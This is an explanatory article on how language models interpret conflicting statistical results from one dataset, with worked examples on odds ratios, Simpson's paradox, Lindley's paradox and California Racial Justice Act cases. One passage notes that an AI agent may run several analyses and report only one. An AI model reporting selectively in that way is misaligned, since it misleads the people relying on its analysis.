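# How language models handle conflicting results from different statistical methods on the same data

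## Statistical results and the models that interpret them

A lawyer looking into racial disparities in California sentencing asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to interpret three results from one set of prison records. The records show which White and Hispanic prisoners received a particular type of sentence. The odds ratio for White prisoners compared with Hispanic prisoners is 0.521, the relative risk is 0.69, and a chi-square test gives a statistic of 12.26 with a p-value of 0.0005.

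The figures come from a sample report in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026), produced by Redo.io, a platform that prepares statistical evidence for resentencing claims. A reader without statistical training could easily think they disagree, because 0.521 looks like a gap of nearly half, 0.69 looks like a gap of less than a third, and 12.26 does not look like a gap at all. Sound statistical methods often give different numbers for the same data, and sometimes lead to different conclusions. Lawyers, doctors and researchers now ask language models to combine such results into one account, and some hand over the raw data and let the model pick the methods too. Judging that account takes some knowledge of what each number measures.

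### One table, three numbers

All three results start from a contingency table, which sorts people by group and by whether some outcome occurred, and counts them. With two groups and one yes-or-no outcome it has four cells:

| | Outcome occurred | Outcome did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White | A | B | A + B |
| White | C | D | C + D |
| Total | A + C | B + D | N |

The formulas use nothing but these counts:

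- Relative risk = [A / (A + B)] ÷ [C / (C + D)]
- Odds ratio = (A × D) / (B × C)
- Chi-square = N × (AD − BC)² / [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

The relative risk is the probability of the outcome in one group divided by the probability in the other. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number who did not. Both ratios equal 1 when the outcome is equally likely in the two groups.

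*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for US judges, gives the example of an invented university that admits 200 of 600 women and 350 of 800 men. Women's chance of admission is 33.3% and men's is 43.8%, so the relative risk for women compared with men is 0.76. Women's odds are 200 to 400, or 0.5, and men's are 350 to 450, or about 0.78, so the odds ratio is 0.64. It is therefore correct to say either that women have a 24% lower chance of admission than men or that they have 36% lower odds.

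The chi-square test compares the observed counts with those expected if sex had nothing to do with admission. At the overall admission rate of 39.3%, about 236 women would get in, but only 200 did. For each of the four cells, the test squares the gap between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results. The formula above is a shortcut to the same total. Here the total is 15.6, far more than chance would usually produce.

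Squaring removes the direction of the gap, so chi-square would still be 15.6 if the university had favored women by the same amount. *Operating with Data*, a statistics primer for heart surgeons, says that such tests can show whether there is an association but cannot quantify it. The statistic also grows with the number of people. Suppose a company hires 52% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chi-square is 1.8, which is not statistically significant. With 10,000 of each, it is 18, which is highly significant, although the relative risk is 1.06 in both cases.

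The order of the groups also matters. The lawyer's ratios are below 1 because they put White prisoners in the numerator. Swapping the groups changes the relative risk from 0.69 to 1.45 and the odds ratio from 0.521 to 1.92. A model that mixes up the order will name the wrong group as the one that received the sentence more often, even if it copies every digit correctly.

### P-values, significance and confidence intervals

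A chi-square of 12.26 is hard for most people to interpret, so software converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the test's assumptions held. For the lawyer's records, "no effect" means no association between ethnic group and sentence type. If that were true and the assumptions held, about 5 datasets in 10,000 would give a chi-square of 12.26 or more.

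The assumptions behind a p-value are easy to forget. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests all of them at once, including the assumption that nobody ran several analyses and kept the one with the smallest p-value. A tiny p-value shows that the data fit badly with the assumptions as a whole, but not which assumption is wrong.

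A p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone is at work, so it cannot also measure how likely that assumption is. Yet people commonly misread a p-value of 0.0005 as a 0.05% chance that the disparity is a fluke. Kaye and Stern call this the transposition fallacy and find it in court opinions, including a 2014 federal appeals decision that read a p-value of 0.068 as a 6.8% chance "that the correlation was due to chance".

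A made-up example shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose analysts test 1,000 sentencing practices, of which 900 treat the groups alike and 100 do not. At a threshold of 0.05, the tests will flag about 45 of the 900 fair practices as unfair by chance. If they also catch 80 of the 100 unfair ones, they flag 125 practices in total, and 45 of those, or 36%, are false alarms. That percentage can't be calculated from any single p-value because it depends on how many practices were unfair to begin with.

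Experts make this mistake too. The American Statistical Association warned against it in a 2016 statement, and Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers. Some textbooks teach the error. *Biostatistics*, a primer for clinicians, defines the p-value as the chance that a researcher is wrong in claiming a difference. Language models presumably learn from a good deal of text that contains the same error.

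A result is statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold that the analyst has chosen, usually 0.05. Significance does not show that an effect is large. The hiring gap of 52% against 49% is only three percentage points, but it becomes significant once enough people apply. A p-value above the threshold also does not show that there is no effect, since a small study can miss a large one.

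Confidence intervals indicate the size of the effect. The lawyer's odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval from 0.364 to 0.745, and the relative risk has one from 0.566 to 0.857. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Greenland and colleagues also describe it as the set of effect sizes that a test on the same data would not reject at the 0.05 level. This is why people check whether an interval for a ratio contains 1, which would mean no effect. Neither of the lawyer's intervals does, which is consistent with the small p-value.

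The 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value over many samples. It is not the probability that the true value lies in this particular interval, although even experts write as if it were. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* points out that the judges' manual explains this correctly in Kaye and Stern's chapter but incorrectly in the regression chapter. An interval also accounts only for random error, so it does not widen to reflect any kinds of cases missing from the prison records.

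### What the numbers are estimates of

An estimand is the quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the estimator, the statistical method used, and the estimate, the number it produces. The paper's main example is a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery, in which some patients have their operation cancelled after joining. One estimand is the difference in effect between the two ways among everyone who joined, and another is the difference only among patients who have surgery. The effect among everyone who joined will tend to be closer to zero, because the way fluids are given during an operation cannot affect patients who never have one.

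Kahan and colleagues also count the summary measure as part of the estimand. An odds ratio and a relative risk therefore have different estimands even when the people, groups and outcome are identical, so there is no reason to expect the same number from both.

*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), written for sociologists, asks researchers to state what they want to estimate in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. The lawyer might ask how many times as likely a White prisoner in these records was to receive this type of sentence as a Hispanic prisoner. This wording makes it clear that the relative risk answers the question and the odds ratio answers a related one. The chi-square test gives evidence about whether there is any association to measure.

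### What a language model does with the request

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes which tokens are likely to come next, given all the text so far. Training sets these probabilities, first on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. When the lawyer pastes in the three results, they become part of the text that the model continues. If the lawyer also included the four counts, the model could work through the chi-square formula step by step in its answer, though less reliably than a program would. Without the counts it cannot redo the test, but it can use the patterns it has learned about odds ratios and p-values to produce an explanation that fits, or appears to fit, the figures.

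An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by writing a program, running it, reading the output or error message, and deciding what to do next. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents that read a dataset's documentation, write and debug the code, choose the measures and specifications, and draft the report. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices. For the sentencing records, it would include choices such as which offenses to include, whether to leave out people with earlier violent convictions, and which test to run. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) studies agents that carry out the whole analysis, from raw data to conclusion, and finds that they can reach different conclusions that are each defensible.

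A model can meet conflicting results in two different situations. In the first, someone gives it finished results and asks it to describe them. Komarla's platform works this way, with ordinary code computing the statistics and the model only writing them up. The disagreement is visible in the results, and anyone can check the model's text against the numbers. The model can, however, misinterpret the results by reversing a comparison, describing odds as probabilities, or treating a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

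In the other case, the model chooses and runs the methods itself, so the disagreement may never appear. An agent that runs only one specification won't find out that five other reasonable ones would have given a different answer. It may also run several and report only one. Either way, the final report can accurately describe the analysis behind it and still mislead because of what the agent left out. Kaye and Stern note that human experts in court can be asked whether they considered alternative approaches and what the results were. Asking an agent the same question requires a record of what it ran.

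The two situations can overlap, as when a user names three methods and has the agent run them. But skill in one is weak evidence of skill in the other. A model could explain supplied results very well and still, as an agent, accept the first specification that runs without an error.

### Four responses to disagreement

Faced with results that differ, a model can pick one, blend them, list them without ranking them, or explain the difference.

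Picking one result is the easiest approach to do badly. For example, a model might take the odds ratio of 0.521 and write that White prisoners were "48% less likely" to receive the sentence. It has then chosen the more dramatic figure and misdescribed it, since the drop in probability is 31%. Komarla says that current models struggle to present conflicting signals without resolving them too early. A model can still choose one result if it gives a reason. If the lawyer's question is about probabilities, the model should lead with the relative risk.

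Blending means merging the results into one figure or one vague phrase. The average of 0.521 and 0.69 is about 0.61, which is not the ratio of anything in the records. Statisticians average results in a meta-analysis, which combines separate studies of one question, but averaging two summaries of a single table adds no information. A vague phrase such as "a moderate disparity" is harder to catch because it contains no number to check.

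A model can look cautious by reporting each result correctly, adding that different methods give different pictures, and stopping there. When the findings oppose each other, this is hedging, because the model doesn't identify which is better supported. Every sentence may be true, but a lawyer using the answer still doesn't know which finding to rely on.

To reconcile the results, a model has to explain what each one measures, why they differ and what they jointly support. For the lawyer, the explanation could read as follows. White prisoners in these records were about 0.69 times as likely as Hispanic prisoners to receive the sentence. The odds ratio is further from 1 because it compares odds, and the gap between the two measures widens when an outcome is common, as it is here. Together, the two ratios imply that roughly 35% of the White prisoners and just over half of the Hispanic prisoners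 received the sentence. The chi-square test shows that an association this strong would be rare if group and sentence were unrelated. All three results support a real difference in rates, but none of them can show that ethnicity caused it.

Sometimes the right conclusion from conflicting results is that the data do not settle the question. If one defensible test gives a p-value of 0.04 and another gives 0.06, a language model can report that the evidence is about equally weak under both, that the results fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold, and what further data would help. Unlike hedging, this tells the reader what is undecided and why.

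## Why sound methods disagree about the same data

Methods can give different results on the same data because they use different scales, approximate chance differently, adjust for different things, or rest on different theories of inference. Differences in scale are harmless once someone explains them, and so are most differences in how tests approximate chance. Differences in adjustment or theory can produce opposite conclusions, and then the reader needs to know which result answers the question being asked.

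### Different scales

Suppose an outcome occurs for 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The relative risk is 1.5. The odds are 60 to 40 in the first group and 40 to 60 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25. If the outcome is ten times rarer, occurring for 60 of 1,000 people in the first group and 40 of 1,000 in the second, the relative risk is still 1.5, but the odds ratio falls to 1.53.

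A little algebra shows why. Call the risk in the first group p₁ and the risk in the second p₀. Then:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] = (p₁ / p₀) × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁) = RR × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

The odds ratio is therefore the relative risk multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for the common outcome and by 0.96/0.94, or about 1.02, for the rare one.

The formula also shows that whenever the two risks differ, the odds ratio and the relative risk are on the same side of 1, with the odds ratio farther from it. If p₁ is larger than p₀, the relative risk and the multiplier are both above 1, so the odds ratio is larger than the relative risk. If p₁ is smaller, both are below 1, so the odds ratio is smaller than the relative risk. If a report gives one ratio above 1 and the other below, someone has swapped the groups or used different people for the two calculations.

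*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for clinicians, describes odds ratios as always "overstating" an effect. That is a little unfair to the odds ratio, since in the first example the odds really are 2.25 times as high. The overstatement comes from reading odds as probabilities, which people do all the time. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a subsidy for rapid malaria tests, where the relative risk of getting tested was 1.45 and the odds ratio was 2.7. It is tempting to write that people with the subsidy were 2.7 times as likely to get tested. Rearranging the formula above shows that this is impossible:

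p₀ = (OR − RR) / [RR × (OR − 1)]

This gives a testing rate of about 51% without the subsidy and 74% with it. A rate 2.7 times as high as 51% would be 137%. The same formula gives the approximate sentencing rates in the lawyer's records from the two ratios alone, so it is a useful check on any text that reports both ratios.

This matters more when the outcome is common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) warns that reading an odds ratio as a relative risk can substantially overestimate the treatment effect once the outcome affects more than 10% of people. The paper examined 193 trials in leading medical journals with a yes-or-no primary outcome. Only 24 reported an odds ratio for that outcome, but in five of those the odds ratio differed from the relative risk by more than 100%.

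Researchers still use odds ratios partly because they can't calculate risk directly from some studies. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many people with a disease to recruit, so the share of participants who have it doesn't measure the risk of getting it. Logistic regression, the usual way to adjust a yes-or-no outcome for other variables, also produces odds ratios. *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression* describes this approach as appropriate for rare outcomes but potentially misleading for common ones.

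The relative risk depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In the table with 1,000 people per group, the first group is 1.5 times as likely to have the outcome but 0.98 times as likely to avoid it (94% against 96%), so the same difference can sound alarming or trivial. Switching outcomes only changes the odds ratio to its reciprocal, from 1.53 to 0.65.

For the first table, a correct reconciliation would contain something like this:

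> The outcome was 1.5 times as likely in the first group (60% against 40%). The odds ratio for the same data is 2.25, which is larger because the outcome is common.

### Different tests near a threshold

The table with 60 and 40 cases per 1,000 also shows how two tests of the same hypothesis can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. If group made no difference, each group would have about 50 cases and 950 people without the outcome. Each of the four observed counts differs from its expected value by 10, so chi-square is 100/50 + 100/50 + 100/950 + 100/950, or 4.21, which gives a p-value of 0.040.

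Software calculates that p-value by comparing 4.21 with a smooth curve, although counts of people are whole numbers. Yates's continuity correction adjusts for this by shrinking each gap by half a person, from 10 to 9.5, which lowers chi-square to 3.80 and raises the p-value to 0.051. The statistical language R and the Python library SciPy apply the correction by default to tables of this shape, but the formula in Komarla's paper omits it. Two analysts can therefore both ask for "a chi-square test" and reach different conclusions about significance without knowingly making a choice.

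Fisher's exact test calculates the probability of each possible split of the 100 cases directly, without the curve. It treats the group sizes and the total number of cases as fixed, and assumes that group makes no difference. Under those conditions, splits at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, have a combined probability of 0.051.

The three tests practically agree. By each, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4 or 5 times in 100. If one of the 100 cases had occurred in the other group, making the split 59 to 41, the uncorrected p-value would be 0.065, so moving one case changes the result more than switching tests does. The uncorrected figure is defensible, because Fisher's test tends to be too cautious when nobody fixed the total number of cases in advance. But an analyst who runs all three tests and reports only the 0.040 violates one of its assumptions, that the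 test was chosen before seeing the results.

An honest account would mention the threshold without leaning on it:

> The evidence for a difference is borderline by every test (p = 0.040 without a continuity correction, 0.051 with one, and 0.051 by Fisher's exact test). The estimated relative risk is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.02 to 2.22.

The choice of test hardly matters when the p-value is far from the threshold. With 60 of 100 against 40 of 100, the p-value is 0.005 without the continuity correction and 0.007 with it. The choice can matter more in small samples. If 8 of 10 people in one group have the outcome and 3 of 10 in the other, the plain chi-square test gives 0.025, the corrected one 0.072 and Fisher's exact test 0.070. Some of the expected counts are 4.5, below the 5 that textbooks usually require for the chi-square approximation. Here a model should give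 Fisher's test more weight and explain why.

### Different adjustments

In the 1980s a group of British doctors compared treatments for kidney stones. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and a keyhole procedure called percutaneous nephrolithotomy succeeded in 83%. When the patients are split by the size of their stones, the order reverses:

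| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81/87 (93%) | 234/270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192/263 (73%) | 55/80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273/350 (78%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association found in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

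Each treatment's overall success rate is a weighted average of its rates for small and large stones, and the weights differ because 25% of the open-surgery patients had small stones, against 77% of the keyhole patients. *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery except for patients with very large stones, so the keyhole procedure got the easier cases. We can remove this advantage by applying each treatment's rates for small and large stones to the same mix of patients, the 357 with small stones and 343 with large ones in the two groups combined. Open surgery then succeeds 83.3% of the time and keyhole surgery 77.9%.

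This conflict is real, since a doctor who relied on the bottom row would choose a different operation from one who relied on the other two. It might seem that another test could settle it. But a chi-square test on the combined table gives a p-value of 0.13, and the standard test for comparing patients within each stone size gives 0.12, in the opposite direction. The p-values are nearly identical, and neither is significant. (The textbooks that use this example seldom mention that.)

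The split table is the better comparison because stone size influenced both which treatment patients got and whether it worked. A variable like this is called a confounder, and comparing patients who are alike on it removes the distortion. Without knowing how the data arose, we could not tell from the counts which comparison to prefer.

The combined figure can be the right one when the data arose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes verbal SAT scores in American high schools, where the average rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002 but fell in every grade band, including from 619 to 607 among A+ students. The declines came from more generous grading, not weaker students. The best students in each band below A+ moved up a band, which lowered the average in both the band they left and the one they joined. Comparing students with the same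 grade is therefore misleading, because the meaning of the grades changed over the period.

The same counts can require different analyses depending on what the subgroups represent. *Causal inference*, a review of a textbook on the subject, describes a drug that appears to reduce survival overall but improves it among men and among women. Sex is a confounder, so the separate results are correct. The textbook then keeps every count but relabels the subgroups as high and low blood pressure after treatment. Blood pressure is a mediator, a step on the path from treatment to outcome, because the drug works partly by lowering it. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would remove part of the drug's effect, so the combined result is the correct one here.

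In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) uses the back-door criterion to tell such cases apart. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Adjusting for a single variable gives the right answer if the treatment does not affect that variable and the variable blocks every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Stone size meets both conditions, provided there are no other such paths. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first condition.

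Pearl shows that adjusting for something that came before the treatment can also create bias. Suppose one hidden factor affects both the treatment and some earlier measurement, while another hidden factor affects both that measurement and the outcome. The measurement causes neither the treatment nor the outcome, and the unadjusted comparison is unbiased. Adjusting for the measurement links the two hidden factors, which biases the comparison.

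Choosing between the combined and the separate estimates requires knowledge from outside the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a confounder and a mediator can generate the same data, so no statistical procedure can tell them apart on those data. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, treats the choice as a causal question that statistical criteria cannot answer. A language model that receives both kidney stone results, but no description of how doctors chose the treatment, can't determine from the numbers which to use. It has to get that background from its training or from the user, or state which assumption it is making.

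The lawyer's sentencing records raise the same difficulty. If past convictions affect sentences and differ between ethnic groups for reasons unrelated to the courts, the lawyer should compare people with similar criminal records. But if biased charging produced some of those convictions, adjusting for them hides part of the disparity the lawyer wants to measure.

After one adjustment reverses the answer, another may reverse it again. Bottou points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and nobody recorded it. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that, for any number of factors, one can construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor is added to the analysis. In their worked example, one treatment succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%,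 and the order reverses three times as three factors are added. Such data are probably rare. In simulations described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of even one reversal in a randomly generated table was no more than about 3%. Still, the possibility is a good reason to prefer randomized trials, where chance alone decides who gets which treatment.

Odds ratios can change after adjustment even when there is no confounding. For example, a randomized trial might have equal numbers of sicker and healthier patients, with treatment raising recovery from 10% to 50% among the sicker patients and from 50% to 90% among the healthier ones. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups. For everyone together, recovery rises from 30% to 70%, which is an odds ratio of 5.4. Neither figure is biased, so a language model given an unadjusted odds ratio of 5.4 and an adjusted one of 9 should not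 conclude that a confounder was hiding part of the effect.

For the kidney stones, the reconciliation has to give the causal reason as well as the numbers:

Keyhole surgery had a higher overall success rate than open surgery (83% against 78%) because doctors used it mostly for small stones, which are easier to treat. Among patients with stones of similar size, open surgery did better. This is the fairer comparison of the treatments, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the patients may still differ in other ways.

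### Different theories of inference

The disagreement that is hardest to explain to a non-statistician arises even when the data, the people and the adjustments are the same. In one city, 49,581 boys and 48,870 girls are born, so boys make up 50.36% of births. Are boys and girls equally likely to be born?

A significance test starts by assuming that boys and girls are equally likely. Among 98,451 births, the expected number of boys is then 49,225.5, and the typical chance variation (the standard deviation) is about 157. The observed number is 355.5 higher, or 2.27 standard deviations. The two-sided p-value is 0.023, so the test rejects equality at the 0.05 level.

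A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which states how probable each possible answer is before the data come in. It then updates those probabilities according to how probable the data are under each answer. Suppose the prior gives a 50% probability to boys and girls being equally likely and spreads the other 50% evenly over every share of boys from 0% to 100%. If the sexes are equally likely, the probability of exactly 49,581 boys in 98,451 births is about 1 in 5,100. Under the spread-out alternative, every number of boys from 0 to 98,451 is equally probable, so the probability is 1 in 98,452. The data are about 19 times as probable if the sexes are equally likely, so the probability of that answer rises from 50% to 95%.

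So one sound method rejects equality while the other gives it a 95% probability. This is Lindley's paradox, named after the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. The methods disagree because the test measures only how well exact equality fits the data, and it fits rather badly. The Bayesian analysis compares equality with a specific alternative, which fits even worse because it puts nearly all its weight on shares the data rule out, such as 20% or 85%. Less than 1% of that weight falls within the 95% confidence interval of 50.05% to 50.67%.

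A less extreme rival changes the answer:

| Prior | Result after seeing the births |
|---|---|
| 50% on exact equality, 50% spread evenly from 0% to 100% boys | 95% probability of exact equality |
| 50% on exact equality, 50% spread evenly from 49% to 51% boys | 28% probability of exact equality |
| No special weight on equality, all spread evenly from 0% to 100% boys | 98.8% probability that boys are more likely than girls |

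The second prior seems far more sensible for human births, and with it the Bayesian analysis leans toward the same conclusion as the test. With the third, which gives exact equality no special treatment, the disagreement disappears.

The disagreement also depends on sample size. With 536 boys in 1,000 births, the p-value is again 0.023, but the first prior then gives equality a posterior probability of about 65% instead of 95%. As the data grow, smaller departures from equality become significant at a fixed threshold of 0.05, but the spread-out alternative predicts them less well. The two approaches are therefore most likely to disagree on large administrative datasets, such as prison records.

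Whether this conflict is real depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who needs the size of the imbalance can ignore it, because the estimate is about 50.4% boys either way. Someone who must decide whether exact equality is true does face a disagreement, and has to defend a prior to resolve it. A model reporting both analyses could write:

In the test, the births fit poorly with exact equality (p = 0.023). The Bayesian analysis favors equality, but only when compared with an alternative that treats every other share of boys as equally plausible. If the alternative is limited to shares between 49% and 51%, the data mildly favor a small excess of boys.

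A sentence that reports a Bayesian result has to state the prior. "A Bayesian analysis found a 95% probability of equality" describes the calculation accurately but omits an assumption that the number depends on.

### Agreement between results from the same data

When methods agree, a likely mistake is to treat their results as independent evidence. For example, a report might state that the odds ratio, the relative risk and the chi-square test "all confirm" a disparity, even though all three are calculated from the same four counts (A, B, C and D). The odds ratio and the relative risk are both above 1 exactly when A × D is larger than B × C, so if one shows a disparity, the other must too. Chi-square also depends on those two products, because its formula includes the square of their difference.

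Treating the results of three methods on the same data as independent can badly inflate the evidence. If three independent studies each had a p-value of 0.04, a standard formula for combining them would give 0.004. If three calculations on one table each gave 0.04, the formula would also give 0.004, even though the extra calculations added no data.

Komarla counts eight possible patterns of agreement and disagreement among the three methods, which is right if each result is classed only as statistically significant or not. These patterns are far from equally likely. The methods cannot disagree about direction, and they mostly disagree about significance when the result is close to the threshold or the counts are small. A mixed pattern is a sign of borderline evidence, and a model should describe it that way instead of reporting a two-to-one majority.

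Agreement is more informative when the analyses make different assumptions. If a disparity persists whether or not the analyst adjusts for prior convictions, the conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. Similarly, if several teams of human analysts study one dataset separately and reach the same answer, it doesn't depend on the choices they made differently. But analyses of the same dataset share its missing records, its coding errors and the effects of chance on who was included. Reducing those effects of chance requires data from different people.

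The average of the lawyer's odds ratio and relative risk was meaningless because the two are on different scales, but an average can mislead even when the scale is the same. Keyhole surgery does better by 4.6 percentage points in the combined kidney stone table, while open surgery does better by 5.4 points after adjusting for stone size. Averaging these results gives a difference close to zero, which would suggest that the operations are equally good, although neither analysis found this.

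## How courts use statistics that disagree

A judge has to grant or deny a motion even when two analyses of the same data disagree, whereas a statistician can publish both. The law determines which comparison matters, how strong the evidence must be and who loses if it falls short. A language model can therefore explain conflicting results correctly and still give a lawyer bad advice, for example by saying that a claim fails because the p-value is 0.08 when the claim does not require statistical significance.

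### California's Racial Justice Act

The sentencing lawyer's figures would be evidence under the Racial Justice Act, which California passed in 2020 in response to the US Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer, relied on a study of the state's death sentences. Its best-known finding was that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for killers of White victims as for killers of Black victims. Lawyers have since misread this odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The majority held that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination, and that the statistics did not prove a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's own case. It did not attack the study's validity, as Chien, Ball and Sundstrom explain in *Proving Actionable Racial Disparity Under the California Racial Justice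 Act*.

Section 745 of the California Penal Code does not require defendants to prove intent. The current text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1071* (2025), allows two kinds of statistical claim. In a charging claim, the defendant must show that he or she faced a more serious charge than similarly situated people of other races who engaged in similar conduct. The defendant must also show that prosecutors in that county more frequently sought or obtained convictions for more serious offenses against people of the defendant's race. A sentencing claim has the same two parts but compares the severity of sentences for the same offense, and it can also be based on the race of the victims.

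"More frequently" here means that the evidence as a whole shows a "significant difference" between similarly situated people and the prosecution fails to establish race-neutral reasons for it. Statistical significance "is a factor the court may consider, but is not necessary".

This wording helps determine which number to lead with. A claim about how often something happened is about rates, so percentages and the relative risk address it directly, while an odds ratio needs translating. The rates must also come from the right county.

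The law is less definite about whether to adjust for prior convictions. Criminal history may be relevant to whether two defendants are similarly situated, but if the defense produces evidence that biased policing may have affected that history, the court must consider that evidence. A judge therefore needs to see the disparity both with and without the adjustment, along with the assumptions behind each figure. If a language model reports only the adjusted figure, its answer relies on an assumption that the court still has to rule on.

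The required strength of evidence rises as a claim proceeds. The Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025), a staff memo for a state advisory body, describes the main steps:

| What the defendant wants | What the defendant must show |
|---|---|
| Records held by the state | A plausible factual basis for thinking a violation could or might have occurred |
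| An evidentiary hearing | Facts that, if true, make a violation substantially likely, which can be less than 50% |
| A remedy | That a violation is more likely than not |

Prisoners without a lawyer can also ask the court to appoint one, and the standard for this is lower than for getting a hearing. A disparity that is too weak to win a case can therefore still be enough to obtain records.

### One table in *People v. Windom*

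Eric Windom was the first defendant to win a statistical claim. Prosecutors in Contra Costa County charged him with a gang-related murder and added a special-circumstance allegation, which raised the possible punishment to life without parole or death. The defense collected seven years of the county's gang-related murder cases and found that prosecutors had made this allegation against 30 of 48 Black defendants and 22 of 41 others.

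In Contra Costa County Superior Court's *Court's Order Re* (2023), the judge found that Black defendants were "43.95%" more likely to face the graver charge, and dismissed the special circumstance for Windom and three co-defendants. But 43.95% is the excess in odds. The prosecution wanted to add two non-Black defendants whose special circumstances it had later dropped, so the court considered both versions of the data. Calculating the other measures from the same counts gives:

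| | 89 defendants | 91 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants facing the graver charge | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Other defendants facing it | 53.7% | 55.8% |
| Relative risk | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Odds ratio | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| p-value (chi-square, uncorrected) | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Black defendants were about 16% more likely to face the more serious charge, or 12% with the two extra cases included. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio in the smaller dataset runs from 0.62 to 3.36, so the data are compatible with a large disparity, no disparity, or a disparity in the other direction.

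The defense expert testified that the disparity was 92% likely to be correlated with race. No significance test can give the probability that a hypothesis is true, and a p-value of 0.40 does not support the expert's claim. The expert also noted that every cell of the table contained at least five people, and the judge took this as a reason to rule out chance. Counts that large make the chi-square test usable, but they do not show whether the result will be significant.

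The prosecution called a forensic accountant but no statistician, so nobody corrected the errors. The judge reasoned that even if the expert's estimate of the probability of chance was off by a factor of six, race would still be the more likely explanation.

The mistaken description then spread. In *Disparate Racial Impact of Discretionary Prosecutorial Charging Decisions in Gang-Related Murder Cases*, Kuluk (2024), who was Windom's lawyer, describes the odds ratio as "also called relative risk" and writes that 1.4395 rules out chance. The committee's staff memo repeats that Black people were "almost 44% more likely" to face the charge. Chien and colleagues, relying on a newspaper report, put the figure at six to eight percent, apparently by mistaking percentage points for percent. A language model that looks up how lawyers describe this case will find several authoritative sources, none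 of which gives the correct relative risk.

The outcome may still have been right. The law doesn't require statistical significance, and the prosecution offered no evidence of a race-neutral reason. An accurate account for the judge would have been less dramatic:

> Prosecutors filed the more serious charge against 62.5% of Black defendants and 53.7% of others, so Black defendants were about 1.16 times as likely to face it. With only 89 defendants, chance alone would often produce a gap this large (p = 0.40). The prosecution has not offered a race-neutral explanation.

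It is hard to tell whether the judge would have ruled the same way on that account, because the order relies heavily on chance being an unlikely explanation.

### What appeals courts have settled

In a July 2025 memo, the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code counted only three statistical claims that a trial court had decided on the merits after an evidentiary hearing. Komarla uses this count as evidence that lawyers need better tools. By December the count had risen to four, according to the committee's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Only Windom's claim succeeded. In two of the others, the courts rejected the expert's methodology and faulted the defense for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. No appeals court had reviewed any of the four on the merits. Richard Couzens, a retired judge, told the committee that "judges are not statisticians,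 and we don't understand that process".

Appeals courts have given more guidance on how a claim begins. In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), the court held that statistics on death penalty charging in Riverside County, together with the facts of several comparable cases, were enough for a defendant to get a hearing. It left open whether statistics alone would be enough. The California Court of Appeal (2026) told a trial court to assess whether a prisoner who wanted a lawyer had stated a plausible claim. In *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern*, another panel allowed a Kern County defendant to obtain records about plea deals because county statistics on murder charges and sentence lengths gave the request a plausible factual foundation (Defend Youth Rights, 2026).

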